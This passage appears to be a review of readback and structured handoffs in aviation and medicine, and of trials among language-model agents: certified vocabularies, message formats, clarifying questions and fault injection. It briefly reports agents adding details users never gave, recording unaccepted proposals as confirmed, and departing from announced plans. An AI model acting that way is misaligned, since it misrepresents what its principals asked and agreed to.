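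Expectations also affect both sides of the exchange. Pilots in the reports sometimes accepted the instruction they had expected instead of the one they received. Some also accepted instructions meant for other aircraft with similar call signs.

Some researchers are using software as a second check on readbacks. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023) describes a combination of two methods that detected 81 per cent of readback errors in real recordings from Icelandic airspace. *SCOPE* (2026) uses a language model for this. In one case, a pilot read back "330" as "30", and the model caught the mistake after another component of the system had accepted it. In another, the model correctly accepted a readback that used different words but kept the essential information. These cases suggest that language models can check a readback, at least when the correct content is a short list of numbers and actions.

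### Structured handoffs in medicine

Hospitals use readback for information that staff give by phone. In the United States, the main hospital accreditor began in 2003 to require staff to read back spoken orders and critical test results. Barenfanger and colleagues (2004) studied 822 calls in which laboratory staff reported results and asked the listener to repeat them. The readbacks exposed errors in 29 calls (3.5 per cent), which the staff could then correct. A result recorded under the wrong patient's name can lead to the wrong treatment.

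Repeating a result shows only that the listener heard it. A nurse can repeat "potassium 6.8" correctly without realising that it is dangerously high. Hospitals therefore also use handoff structures that include an interpretation and a plan. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) explains that these tools are meant to reduce the burden of a handover by giving it a consistent structure, so that staff rely less on memory.

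SBAR stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. A nurse phoning a doctor says what is happening now, gives the relevant history, says what she thinks is wrong, and then says what the doctor should do. The last two parts prompt the nurse to state an opinion she might otherwise only hint at. In the Avianca exchanges, controllers would have found a recommendation such as "we must land immediately" much harder to treat as routine.

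I-PASS is more detailed and is mainly for changes of shift:

- **Illness severity:** how sick the patient is.
- **Patient summary:** what brought the patient in, what has happened since and the current plan.
- **Action list:** what the next doctor has to do, and by when.
- **Situation awareness and contingency plans:** what might go wrong and how to respond.
- **Synthesis by receiver:** the next doctor summarises the handoff, asks questions and restates the main actions.

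In the final step, the receiver reads back what the message means. To do this, the receiver has to decide which facts matter and what follows from them, so the sender can notice a wrong conclusion as well as a misheard word.

The best-known test of I-PASS is *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer and colleagues, 2014). It compared errors in the care of children across 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals, during six months before and six months after the hospitals introduced the programme. Nurses looked for possible errors in patients' records and staff reports, and doctors who didn't know which period a case came from then classified them.

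| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | down 23% |
| Preventable adverse events (harm caused by an error) | 4.7 | 3.3 | down 30% |
| Adverse events that were not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 | not significant |

The spoken handoffs took about two and a half minutes per patient in both periods, so the improvement didn't require longer conversations. But errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals.

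No hospital served as a comparison group during the same months, so other safety improvements could explain part of the fall in errors. Non-preventable events did not clearly change, which is some reassurance, because they should also have fallen if the nurses had simply become less thorough in looking for problems. The hospitals also introduced the whole programme at once, including training, written templates, and observation with feedback from senior doctors, so the results can't show how much the receiver's synthesis contributed.

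Later results from more hospitals were also positive, but they relied on a weaker measure, doctors' own reports. In 2023, Starmer and colleagues reported that harmful events that doctors linked to poor handoffs fell by 47 per cent across 32 hospitals that had adopted I-PASS. Doctors who have just completed a training programme may remember or judge such events differently.

Other studies found less benefit. Parent and colleagues (2018) introduced a version of I-PASS in eight intensive care units in random order, a stronger design because units that had changed could be compared with units still using their old method. Poor handoffs less often left doctors feeling unprepared for a shift, but patients' time in intensive care and on ventilators did not change significantly. Müller and colleagues (2018) reviewed 11 studies of SBAR that measured 26 patient outcomes, of which only eight improved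 significantly.

The evidence from medicine supports structured handoffs, especially within a programme that trains people and checks how they use the structure. The evidence for any single form or acronym is weaker. A developer who puts the five headings of I-PASS into an agent's instructions would be adopting the part of the programme that is easiest to copy, which may not be the part that reduced errors.

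### When the receiver can copy every word

Readback in aviation and on hospital phone lines mainly catches errors of hearing and memory. An agent receives its message as text and can reproduce it exactly. If the policy agent writes "flag high-risk transfers" and the execution agent replies "I will flag high-risk transfers", the readback matches, but the two may still have different transfers in mind. Similarly, the Pan Am crew and the controller at Tenerife could agree on the word "third" and still have different taxiways in mind.

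A simple model shows how much this matters. Let m be the chance that the receiver misreads a message, s the chance that its readback shows the misreading, and c the chance that the sender then notices. If noticing always leads to a successful correction, the chance that a misreading remains is

m × (1 − s × c)

Suppose receivers misread 4 of every 100 handoffs and senders notice 90 per cent of the errors that a readback shows. If the readback shows every misreading, as it nearly does when a pilot repeats a wrong number, only 0.4 misreadings per 100 handoffs remain. If agents mostly copy the sender's words, so that the readback shows only one misreading in ten, about 3.6 remain, even though senders are just as attentive.

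The receiver should restate the task, its limits and the expected output in new words. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), a study of conversations between people and models, counts both "I see" and repeating part of someone's words as ways to signal understanding. Repetition is often enough between people, but it's weaker evidence from a language model, which can repeat a phrase correctly and still apply it wrongly.

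A readback can also reword an instruction without showing how the receiver interprets it. For example, "I will mark the transfers that carry a high risk" gives no standard for high risk. A borderline example reveals more, because the receiver has to decide whether it counts. A readback should also name any file or permission that the receiver lacks. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), which tested agents in company workflows, describes one that delegated a quality check before creating the code branch that the check needed. If the receiver had listed what it needed before starting, it could have revealed that the branch was missing.

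### A sample handoff and readback

In this invented example, the policy agent gives the execution agent a much fuller version of the earlier instruction about 500 bank transfers.

| Part | Handoff from the policy agent | Readback from the execution agent |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Do not release or block any payment. Only the duty manager may do that. | I will leave every payment as it is. Stopping or sending one is the duty manager's decision. |
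| Task | Review the 500 transfers in Monday's queue and flag those that a person should see before payment. | I will go through the whole queue and pick out transfers for someone to look at before the money leaves. |
| Standard | Flag any transfer that raises a concern, even a mild one. A supplier's change of bank details this month always counts. | A small doubt is enough. If a supplier changed its details on the 12th, I would flag a transfer requested on the 14th but not one requested on the 9th. |
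| Facts | Police are investigating the supplier Harrow. This comes from an email that you cannot open. | I have no file on Harrow. I will rely on your message and flag every transfer to it. |
| Output | List each flagged transfer with a reason, and state how many you reviewed. | You will get transfer numbers with reasons, and a total. If I review fewer than 500, I will list the ones I missed. |

Four of the five readbacks match what the policy agent meant, but the readback of the standard doesn't. A transfer requested on the 9th is still in the queue, so the money would go to the new account, and the policy agent meant for a person to check it. The policy agent replies that the request date doesn't matter. The execution agent restates the corrected rule with both dates and then starts work.

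The execution agent saw no gap in the instruction, so a rule to ask clarifying questions when in doubt would probably not have caught this misreading. The example with two dates revealed it, though a different example might not have. A few examples can't rule out every disagreement, for the same reason that a test on 300 transfers can't.

This handoff states the limits first because a reader who sees a plan or deadline before the obstacle may take an order to stop as a small change to work already under way. Sun and colleagues tested some handoffs that put the plan or deadline first.

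Such a readback is too slow to use for every message. Pilots read back headings and runways but not greetings, and an agent looking up a public phone number doesn't need to explain its understanding first. A readback makes more sense before an agent spends money, deletes data, sends something outside the company or begins hours of work. One good readback can reveal an error, even though no number of replies would give the agents common knowledge in the strict sense.

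### When the sender is wrong too

A readback protects against a misreading of the user's request only if the sender compares it with that request. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of AI search, a model that delegated a question often added details the user had not given. When GPT-5 had to delegate, it specified a medium in up to 98 per cent of its queries about books from before its training cutoff. For newer books, only 4 to 6 per cent of the mediums it added were correct. Sometimes the second model answered the altered question correctly and so gave the user a wrong answer.

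A readback to GPT-5 would probably not have helped in those cases. The second model would have restated the altered question, and GPT-5 would have approved it because it matched GPT-5's own assumption. The same problem occurs when a controller misspeaks and the pilot accurately repeats the mistake. Catching the error requires checking the restated question against the user's original request, or with the user.

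*Signed but Not Safe* (2026) tests a setup with a compliance checker that reads the handoff and the proposed decision but can't see the user's request. Such a checker can find a decision that breaks a rule in the handoff, but it can't tell when the first agent has left a rule out.

Two copies of the same model may also share a misreading. If both take "urgent" to refer to deadlines when the user meant severe symptoms, the receiver's paraphrase will match the sender's misreading. A different model might catch the error, but it could also reject a correct reading. If 96 of 100 handoffs are correct to begin with and the sender wrongly rejects 5 per cent of correct readbacks, it will reject about five of them, more than the 3.6 misreadings it would catch in the better case above. Each false alarm takes time and may lead the receiver to abandon a correct reading.

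Agents may also treat silence as approval. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) tested personal assistants that remember earlier conversations. When the assistants stored a proposal that the user had never accepted, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86 to 100 per cent of the time. An agent with this habit could send a readback, receive no answer and later treat its own interpretation as agreed. The paper proposes keeping a ledger of who proposed each arrangement and whether the other side accepted it, and checking the ledger before any consequential action. A team of agents could likewise begin a risky task only after the sender has explicitly accepted the readback.

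A correct readback does not guarantee the right action. *DPBench* (2026) had five agents compete for shared resources in a version of the dining philosophers problem, where each philosopher needs two forks to eat. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash did what they had announced only 76.2 per cent of the time, though some may have had good reason to change their plans after reading the others' messages. Without messages, about 90 per cent of runs ended in deadlock. Three rounds of messages eliminated the deadlocks, but one round did not.

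### Direct tests between agents are scarce

Researchers have published very few direct tests of readback between language-model agents. A good test would give pairs of agents the same complete handoffs and compare three versions: no readback, a readback that copies the message, and a readback in new words. It would score the receiver's understanding before and after the sender's correction and count false alarms. It would also allow agents the same amount of text in every version, because an agent may do better simply from having more room to reason.

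Yang and colleagues have run part of such a test. In their probe, the receiver picks the task it has inferred, which is close to a multiple-choice readback. However, a researcher who already knows the intended task marks the answer. In a real team, the sender would have to recognise the error from a free-text reply, and the experiment does not show how well it would do so.

*The Handoff Tax* (2026) looks at who should write the summary when one model takes over a programming task from another. In one version of the experiments, the new model reads the full record of the work so far and writes its own summary before continuing. This resembles the last step of I-PASS, in which the receiver summarizes the handoff. However, the previous model doesn't check the new model's summary, so nobody can correct a misreading.

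*Facts Without Rules* (2026) provides the closest counterpart to a clinical template. It tests whether agents keep the rules attached to a piece of information when they pass it on, using 36 scenarios to compare free summaries with a template divided into sections and a format with fixed fields. It also tests a free summary with an instruction to keep the rules, which helps separate the effect of the format from the effect of being told what to preserve. But these handoffs are one-way and lack the receiver's reply that aviation and I-PASS both rely on.

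The best example of a readback in recorded agent runs is a cloud-services negotiation in Shekkizhar and colleagues' study. The buyer's agent asked the seller's agent to check its terms, and their records matched afterwards. The researchers did not assign pairs to use or skip this check, so the agents that used it may have been more careful in other ways.

Agents are unlikely to read messages back unless instructed to. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research finding that language models check and confirm understanding far less than people do, and tend to proceed as if they already shared common ground with the user. It also warns that people who feel understood may put less effort into checking the answer that follows. If agents respond in the same way, a fluent readback could make a sender less careful in checking the finished work. In studies cited by *Structured State Reconciliation for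 Human-AI Task Handover*, clinicians who reviewed fluent handoff summaries drafted by language models found omissions and misdescriptions that a person had to correct.

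## Trials of remedies among language-model agents

A readback checks one handoff at a time. In the certification protocol of Schoenegger and colleagues, two agents compare how they use words before any work begins, and afterwards rely only on words they apply alike.

### Certifying a word

Suppose the policy agent and the execution agent both judge the same 100 past transfers. A transfer counts as a contradiction if one agent calls it "high-risk" and the other refuses to. A public ledger records every verdict, so an outsider can check the number of contradictions.

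A sample may contain fewer contradictions than the agents' usual rate would produce. The procedure therefore calculates an upper limit on the true rate, called the Wilson bound. If the agents contradict each other in c of k comparisons, and p = c/k, the bound is

u = [p + z²/2k + z√(p(1 − p)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k)

where z is 1.645 for 95 per cent confidence. A word joins the certified vocabulary if u is no higher than a chosen threshold. The agents must also both have given verdicts on a large enough share of the cases.

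If the threshold is 5 per cent, a word with one contradiction in 100 comparisons passes. The numerator is 0.0100 + 0.0135 + 0.0212, or about 0.0448, and dividing by 1.0271 gives a bound of 4.4 per cent. With two contradictions the bound is 5.9 per cent and the word fails. Rare words fail for lack of data, because a word with fewer than 52 comparisons can't pass even if the agents never contradict each other.

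The bound is approximate, and the chance of wrongly passing a word varies with the sample. A word with a true contradiction rate of 5 per cent would pass the 100-comparison test about 3.7 per cent of the time and a 52-comparison test about 6.9 per cent. A company that tests hundreds of words should therefore expect to certify a few that should have failed.

In simulations with six colour words, agents restricted to certified words disagreed about 2 per cent of the time. Without the restriction, they disagreed 7.4 per cent of the time when their meanings had drifted moderately and 40.7 per cent when each agent used the words at random. The restriction therefore reduced disagreement by 72 and 96 per cent, but it left agents with fewer usable words. After moderate drift, they kept an average of 2.6 words out of six. With random meanings, 95 of 100 runs certified no words at all, so the 96 per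 cent reduction comes mostly from agents that had no words they could use. Even agents with identical meanings, which differed only through added noise, kept 3.8 words on average.

Schoenegger and colleagues also tried the procedure on two copies of a small Qwen model that they had trained to moderate content differently. "Benign" and "sensitive" passed, but "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate" failed, so the agents lost the words that moderators need most. Disagreement on new cases fell from 5.3 to 2.6 per cent. The test used only 50 cases and two certified words, so the lower figure probably reflects one or two contradictions.

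Words can change meaning after certification. When the researchers simulated such a change, disagreement rose to 4.6 per cent until a new round of tests removed the affected word. They propose recovering a removed word by having the agent with fewer recorded verdicts on it adopt the other's usage. The agents would then agree, but that usage may not be what their principal intended.

The procedure certifies single words, so two agents could agree on "high" and on "risk" and still differ on "high-risk". It also assumes that agents answer the test honestly, which is doubtful when they work for competing principals.

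### Fixed fields against free English

Another remedy is to change the form of the message. MetaGPT, one of the frameworks behind the MAST traces, was an early attempt to structure agents' messages. Its agents post to a shared pool and subscribe to the messages relevant to their roles (Jia, Deng and colleagues, *MAS-FIRE*, 2026). But MetaGPT also fixes the roles and the order of work, so its results can't isolate the effect of structuring the messages.

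Bai and Shi (2026), in *MAS-PromptBench*, changed the format and kept the rest of the set-up the same. Agents wrote in free English, filled named slots in English, or filled fields that mostly accepted only set options. The fields covered matters such as status, evidence, confidence and next action. Four team layouts took two tests, one of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages and one of programming. Two optimisers, programs that rewrite agents' instructions using feedback from earlier runs, then tried to improve each team. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

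| Message format | Original instructions | After MAS-GEPA | After MAS-MIPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free English | 21.1 | 22.8 | 21.3 |
| Named slots, filled in English | 18.6 | 21.0 | 23.4 |
| Named fields with set options | 17.9 | 22.1 | 24.1 |

Free English did best with the original instructions and stayed slightly ahead when MAS-GEPA rewrote them, but it came last when MAS-MIPRO rewrote them. The fields with set options gained most from the rewriting, perhaps because agents needed better guidance on filling them in. Their lead under MAS-MIPRO is fragile, since about two-thirds of it comes from one layout on one test, where the score rose from 28 to 48 per cent.

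The early deficit may have had little to do with how agents understood each other. In one layout, where the agents work alone and then vote without exchanging any messages, they scored 28 per cent on the Wikipedia questions in free English and 22 per cent with set options. The fixed format may have made their answers worse, although the six-point gap could also be chance.

In *CypherMAS*, Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy (2026) removed almost all the meaning from the messages. Each of 25 agents held a coded text that only one other agent could decode, and had to send it to that agent through its neighbours and get the answer back. Free English raised the average success rate for seven of eleven open-weight models and lowered it for four. For example, Qwen3.8-27B's success rate rose from 55 to 96 per cent when the agents formed a chain, while Gemma4-31B's fell from 89 to 77 per cent in a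 ring. Each figure is the average of only three runs, and the results sometimes varied widely between runs.

Neither format consistently led to fewer messages. In the chain, GLM-5.2 sent 1,248 messages with fixed fields and 573 in free English, because 45 per cent of its structured messages were duplicates. Qwen3.6-27B sent 549 with fixed fields and 1,156 in free English. Kostromin and colleagues attribute such increases with free English to wordy requests that prompted agents to seek confirmation. One clear advantage of fixed fields was that software could classify each message as misrouted, dropped or repeated.

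Structured messages can also be shorter. *LDP* (2026) proposes a protocol with typed fields for the task, the instruction and the expected output. These messages used 765 tokens on average, compared with 1,215 for plain text, with no significant change in quality. Wrapping the text in A2A's JSON format used only 7 per cent fewer tokens than plain text, since the wording inside stayed the same.

A structured format helps only if the model can produce it. *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (2026) compared structured and plain-language tool requests, which are simpler than messages between agents. Two models scored zero with structured requests, mostly because they failed to write valid JSON. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 33.7 points higher with structured requests, while GPT-5 did about equally well with both.

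Software can reject invalid JSON and make the sender try again, but it can't detect a misreading in a valid field. Suppose the policy agent must set a field called "severity" to low, medium or high. A format check would reject "quite bad", but it would accept "high" from an agent that means any real concern and pass it to one that takes "high" to mean the top band. None of these comparisons measured such errors. Fixed options would at least make them easier to look for, because developers could run the certification test on three words instead of a whole vocabulary.

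### Whether agents ask, and what they ask

A receiver that notices a gap can ask about it, but current models seldom do. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operated a computer for simulated users who left some requirements unstated. On information-finding tasks, where most of the omissions occurred, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 per cent. No other model exceeded 5 per cent. Agents asked far more often when the user had told them to check before acting.

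Only 24 per cent of the 609 questions that the models asked concerned something the user had left out. Another 53 per cent concerned something the user had already stated, and the rest concerned no requirement at all. The answers could also cause a task to fail. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users named 2025 or 2026. All four runs failed because the website had data only for 2024, while a run with the original request and no question succeeded. These simulated users often invented details, which makes the test harsher than a conversation with someone who knows what they want. An agent that answers on its principal's behalf might also invent details.

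*AM-Bench* (2026) likewise found that agents asked few questions when a task's limits were unclear, and estimated that asking did little to improve compliance with those limits. It advises users to state the limits before delegating.

Telling a model to ask is not enough, according to Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*. In their experiments, prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing detail. Their training method therefore scores each question by how much the reply helps a second, fixed model predict the correct answer:

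gain = log P(correct answer | request and reply) − log P(correct answer | request)

A separate reward depends on whether the request was really ambiguous, so that the model also learns when not to ask.

Training can reduce the number of questions an agent needs to ask. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a trained model questioned a simulated user before a programming task. It matched GPT-5's success rate of 36.80 per cent with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. But in *CLEAT* (2026), a trained model resolved every required point in only 34.87 per cent of tasks with missing information and 51.49 per cent of those with false premises. It answered correctly more often than that, so it gave some correct answers while leaving required points unresolved.

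Those trials involve a person, real or simulated. For messages between agents, the closest trial is that of Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAsk*, who placed a small trained model at every handoff. It reads the outgoing message and decides whether to ask a question, which agent to ask and how to word it. They first had annotators sort the handoff errors in 824 run logs into four types:

- **Signal corruption (36.8 per cent):** a wrong value or malformed result passes down the chain as if it were correct.
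- **Data gap (29.1 per cent):** the message omits a needed detail, such as a unit or a condition.
- **Referential drift (27.3 per cent):** agents take a name, pronoun or variable to refer to different things.
- **Capability gap (6.8 per cent):** an agent receives work that doesn't suit its role.

Referential drift is close to misreading, which MAST has no category for, and it accounts for a large share of the errors that annotators found. But the percentages don't measure how often errors occur across all handoffs. Annotators can also spot agents using two names for one record much more easily than agents applying different thresholds to the same word.

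The clarifier raised accuracy by at most 4.69 per cent across five benchmarks and added less than 10 per cent to time and cost. Training rewarded it for questions that needed no follow-up and penalized it for having to ask again. An unnoticed misunderstanding of a reply would also have left no apparent need for a follow-up, so only the separate reward for the final result could discourage it.

Asking creates a further problem if the other agent doesn't know the answer and has to pass the question to a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that several paused agents may then be waiting for the same person. An agent can keep looking for the answer while it waits, for example in a project's tests or earlier discussions, and withdraw the question if it finds it.

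In *Agent-Based Detection and Resolution of Incompleteness and Ambiguity*, Naik, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to spare people clarifying questions. Before a model answered a person's question, another agent classified it as incomplete, ambiguous or normal and rewrote it if necessary. Exchanges became shorter and answers improved, but the method required extra model calls. If it were used between agents, the rewriting agent might make a message clearer without finding out what the sender meant, for example by changing "high-risk" to "in the top severity band".

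### Planting an error and watching for recovery

Researchers can also introduce errors on purpose, a method called fault injection. Jia and colleagues planted 15 kinds of fault in three systems, running each system on GPT-5 and then on DeepSeek-V3. They scored each system by the share of its normally solved tasks that it still solved with the fault. The table compares MetaGPT, where work passes down a line of agents, with Table-Critic, where a judge checks answers about data tables and sends bad ones back.

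| Planted fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated, looping or misdirected messages | over 93% | not tested |
| Two conflicting roles given to one agent | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Vague or contradictory instructions | at most 13.7% | 17–41% |
| An order to trust another agent's output | 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |

Only the first row covers what Jia and colleagues call communication faults. MetaGPT's software filtered these out with fixed rules before they could do much damage. The most harmful faults were in the content of instructions, where no such rule applied.

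To make one instruction vague, the researchers replaced "Sort by revenue descending" with "Organize the data appropriately", and no reader could recover the original from that. The low scores for vague instructions therefore don't show that agents misread English. Some agents noticed the vagueness but had no channel for asking questions. Training these agents to ask would have been useless until a developer added one.

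In the last row, Table-Critic's judge was instructed to accept another agent's answers without checking them. The weaker model did better than GPT-5 because it often did not follow this instruction, while GPT-5 usually did. Developers who tell agents to treat every handoff as authoritative may therefore be preventing them from catching errors, especially if the models follow instructions well.

Another experiment, *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), damaged 15,882 messages across 100 tasks, including web administration, online shopping and software repair, and measured whether the team received any warning. Every failure came with an immediate signal when a final message containing evidence never arrived, but when the message arrived with parts missing, 76.2 per cent of failures were silent and the next agent carried on as normal.

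The team's layout mattered more than its model. Teams whose layout sent the evidence to the deciding agent by two routes succeeded in 53.0 per cent of the damaged runs, compared with about 3 per cent for the two layouts with a single route. In a matched set of runs, switching to the two-route layout turned 19.3 to 27.0 per cent of failures into successes, while switching models did so for at most 4.5 per cent.

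Zhou and colleagues then tested a repair in which software checked whether the evidence was complete and consistent, and fetched it again if it wasn't. They call this "guarded readback", although the system goes back to the source instead of having the receiver restate the message. Success rose from 55.6 to 100 per cent when content was missing, and from 50.0 to 100 per cent when the evidence belonged to the wrong item. Fetching only after a failed check took two fewer requests per undamaged run than fetching every time, a reduction of about 13 to 15 per cent.

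The repair needed an undamaged copy. In 18 runs with a single route, it succeeded in all 18 when only the first delivery was corrupt and in none when the replacement was corrupt too. It also needed a list of what the evidence should contain, and an agent that received every field but misread one would have passed the check. Zhou and colleagues scored one run with a correct final answer as a failure because three required pieces of evidence were missing.

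Agents can also repair planted errors by reviewing one another's messages. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* let agents challenge each other's output and added an inspector to correct messages. These measures repaired up to 96.4 per cent of the errors.

### Which remedy treats which failure

The trials used different tasks and measures, so comparing their effect sizes can't establish which remedy works best. They do show what kind of failure each remedy can address.

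| Remedy | Failure it treats | Effect | Realism of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified vocabulary (Schoenegger and colleagues) | Two agents apply a word differently | Disagreement fell from 5.3% to 2.6% | Low: small models trained to disagree, six words |
| Fields with set options (Bai and Shi) | Missing or disorganised content | 3.2 points worse at first; 0.7 worse or 2.8 better after tuning, depending on the optimiser | Moderate: agents' own messages, benchmark questions |
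| A clarifier at each handoff (Lin and colleagues) | Omissions, unclear references, wrong values | Accuracy up by at most 4.69% | Moderate: agents' own errors, benchmark questions |
| Checking and refetching evidence (Zhou and colleagues) | Missing or altered evidence | Success rose from about half to 100% | Mixed: realistic tasks, planted faults |

The largest gain came from a test in which the researchers had caused the damage and knew what a sound message contained. The gains were a few points when agents made their own mistakes. Improved role instructions and extra checks in ChatDev appeared to do better, but they were tested on only 32 tasks.

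Only the first remedy in the table addresses receivers that don't notice a gap in the message, and its test was the least realistic. Yang and colleagues' guided rewriting also reduces misreading, and it requires adding only a sentence that states the expected output. A readback with a borderline example could catch the remaining misreadings, but no one has yet tested it directly between agents.
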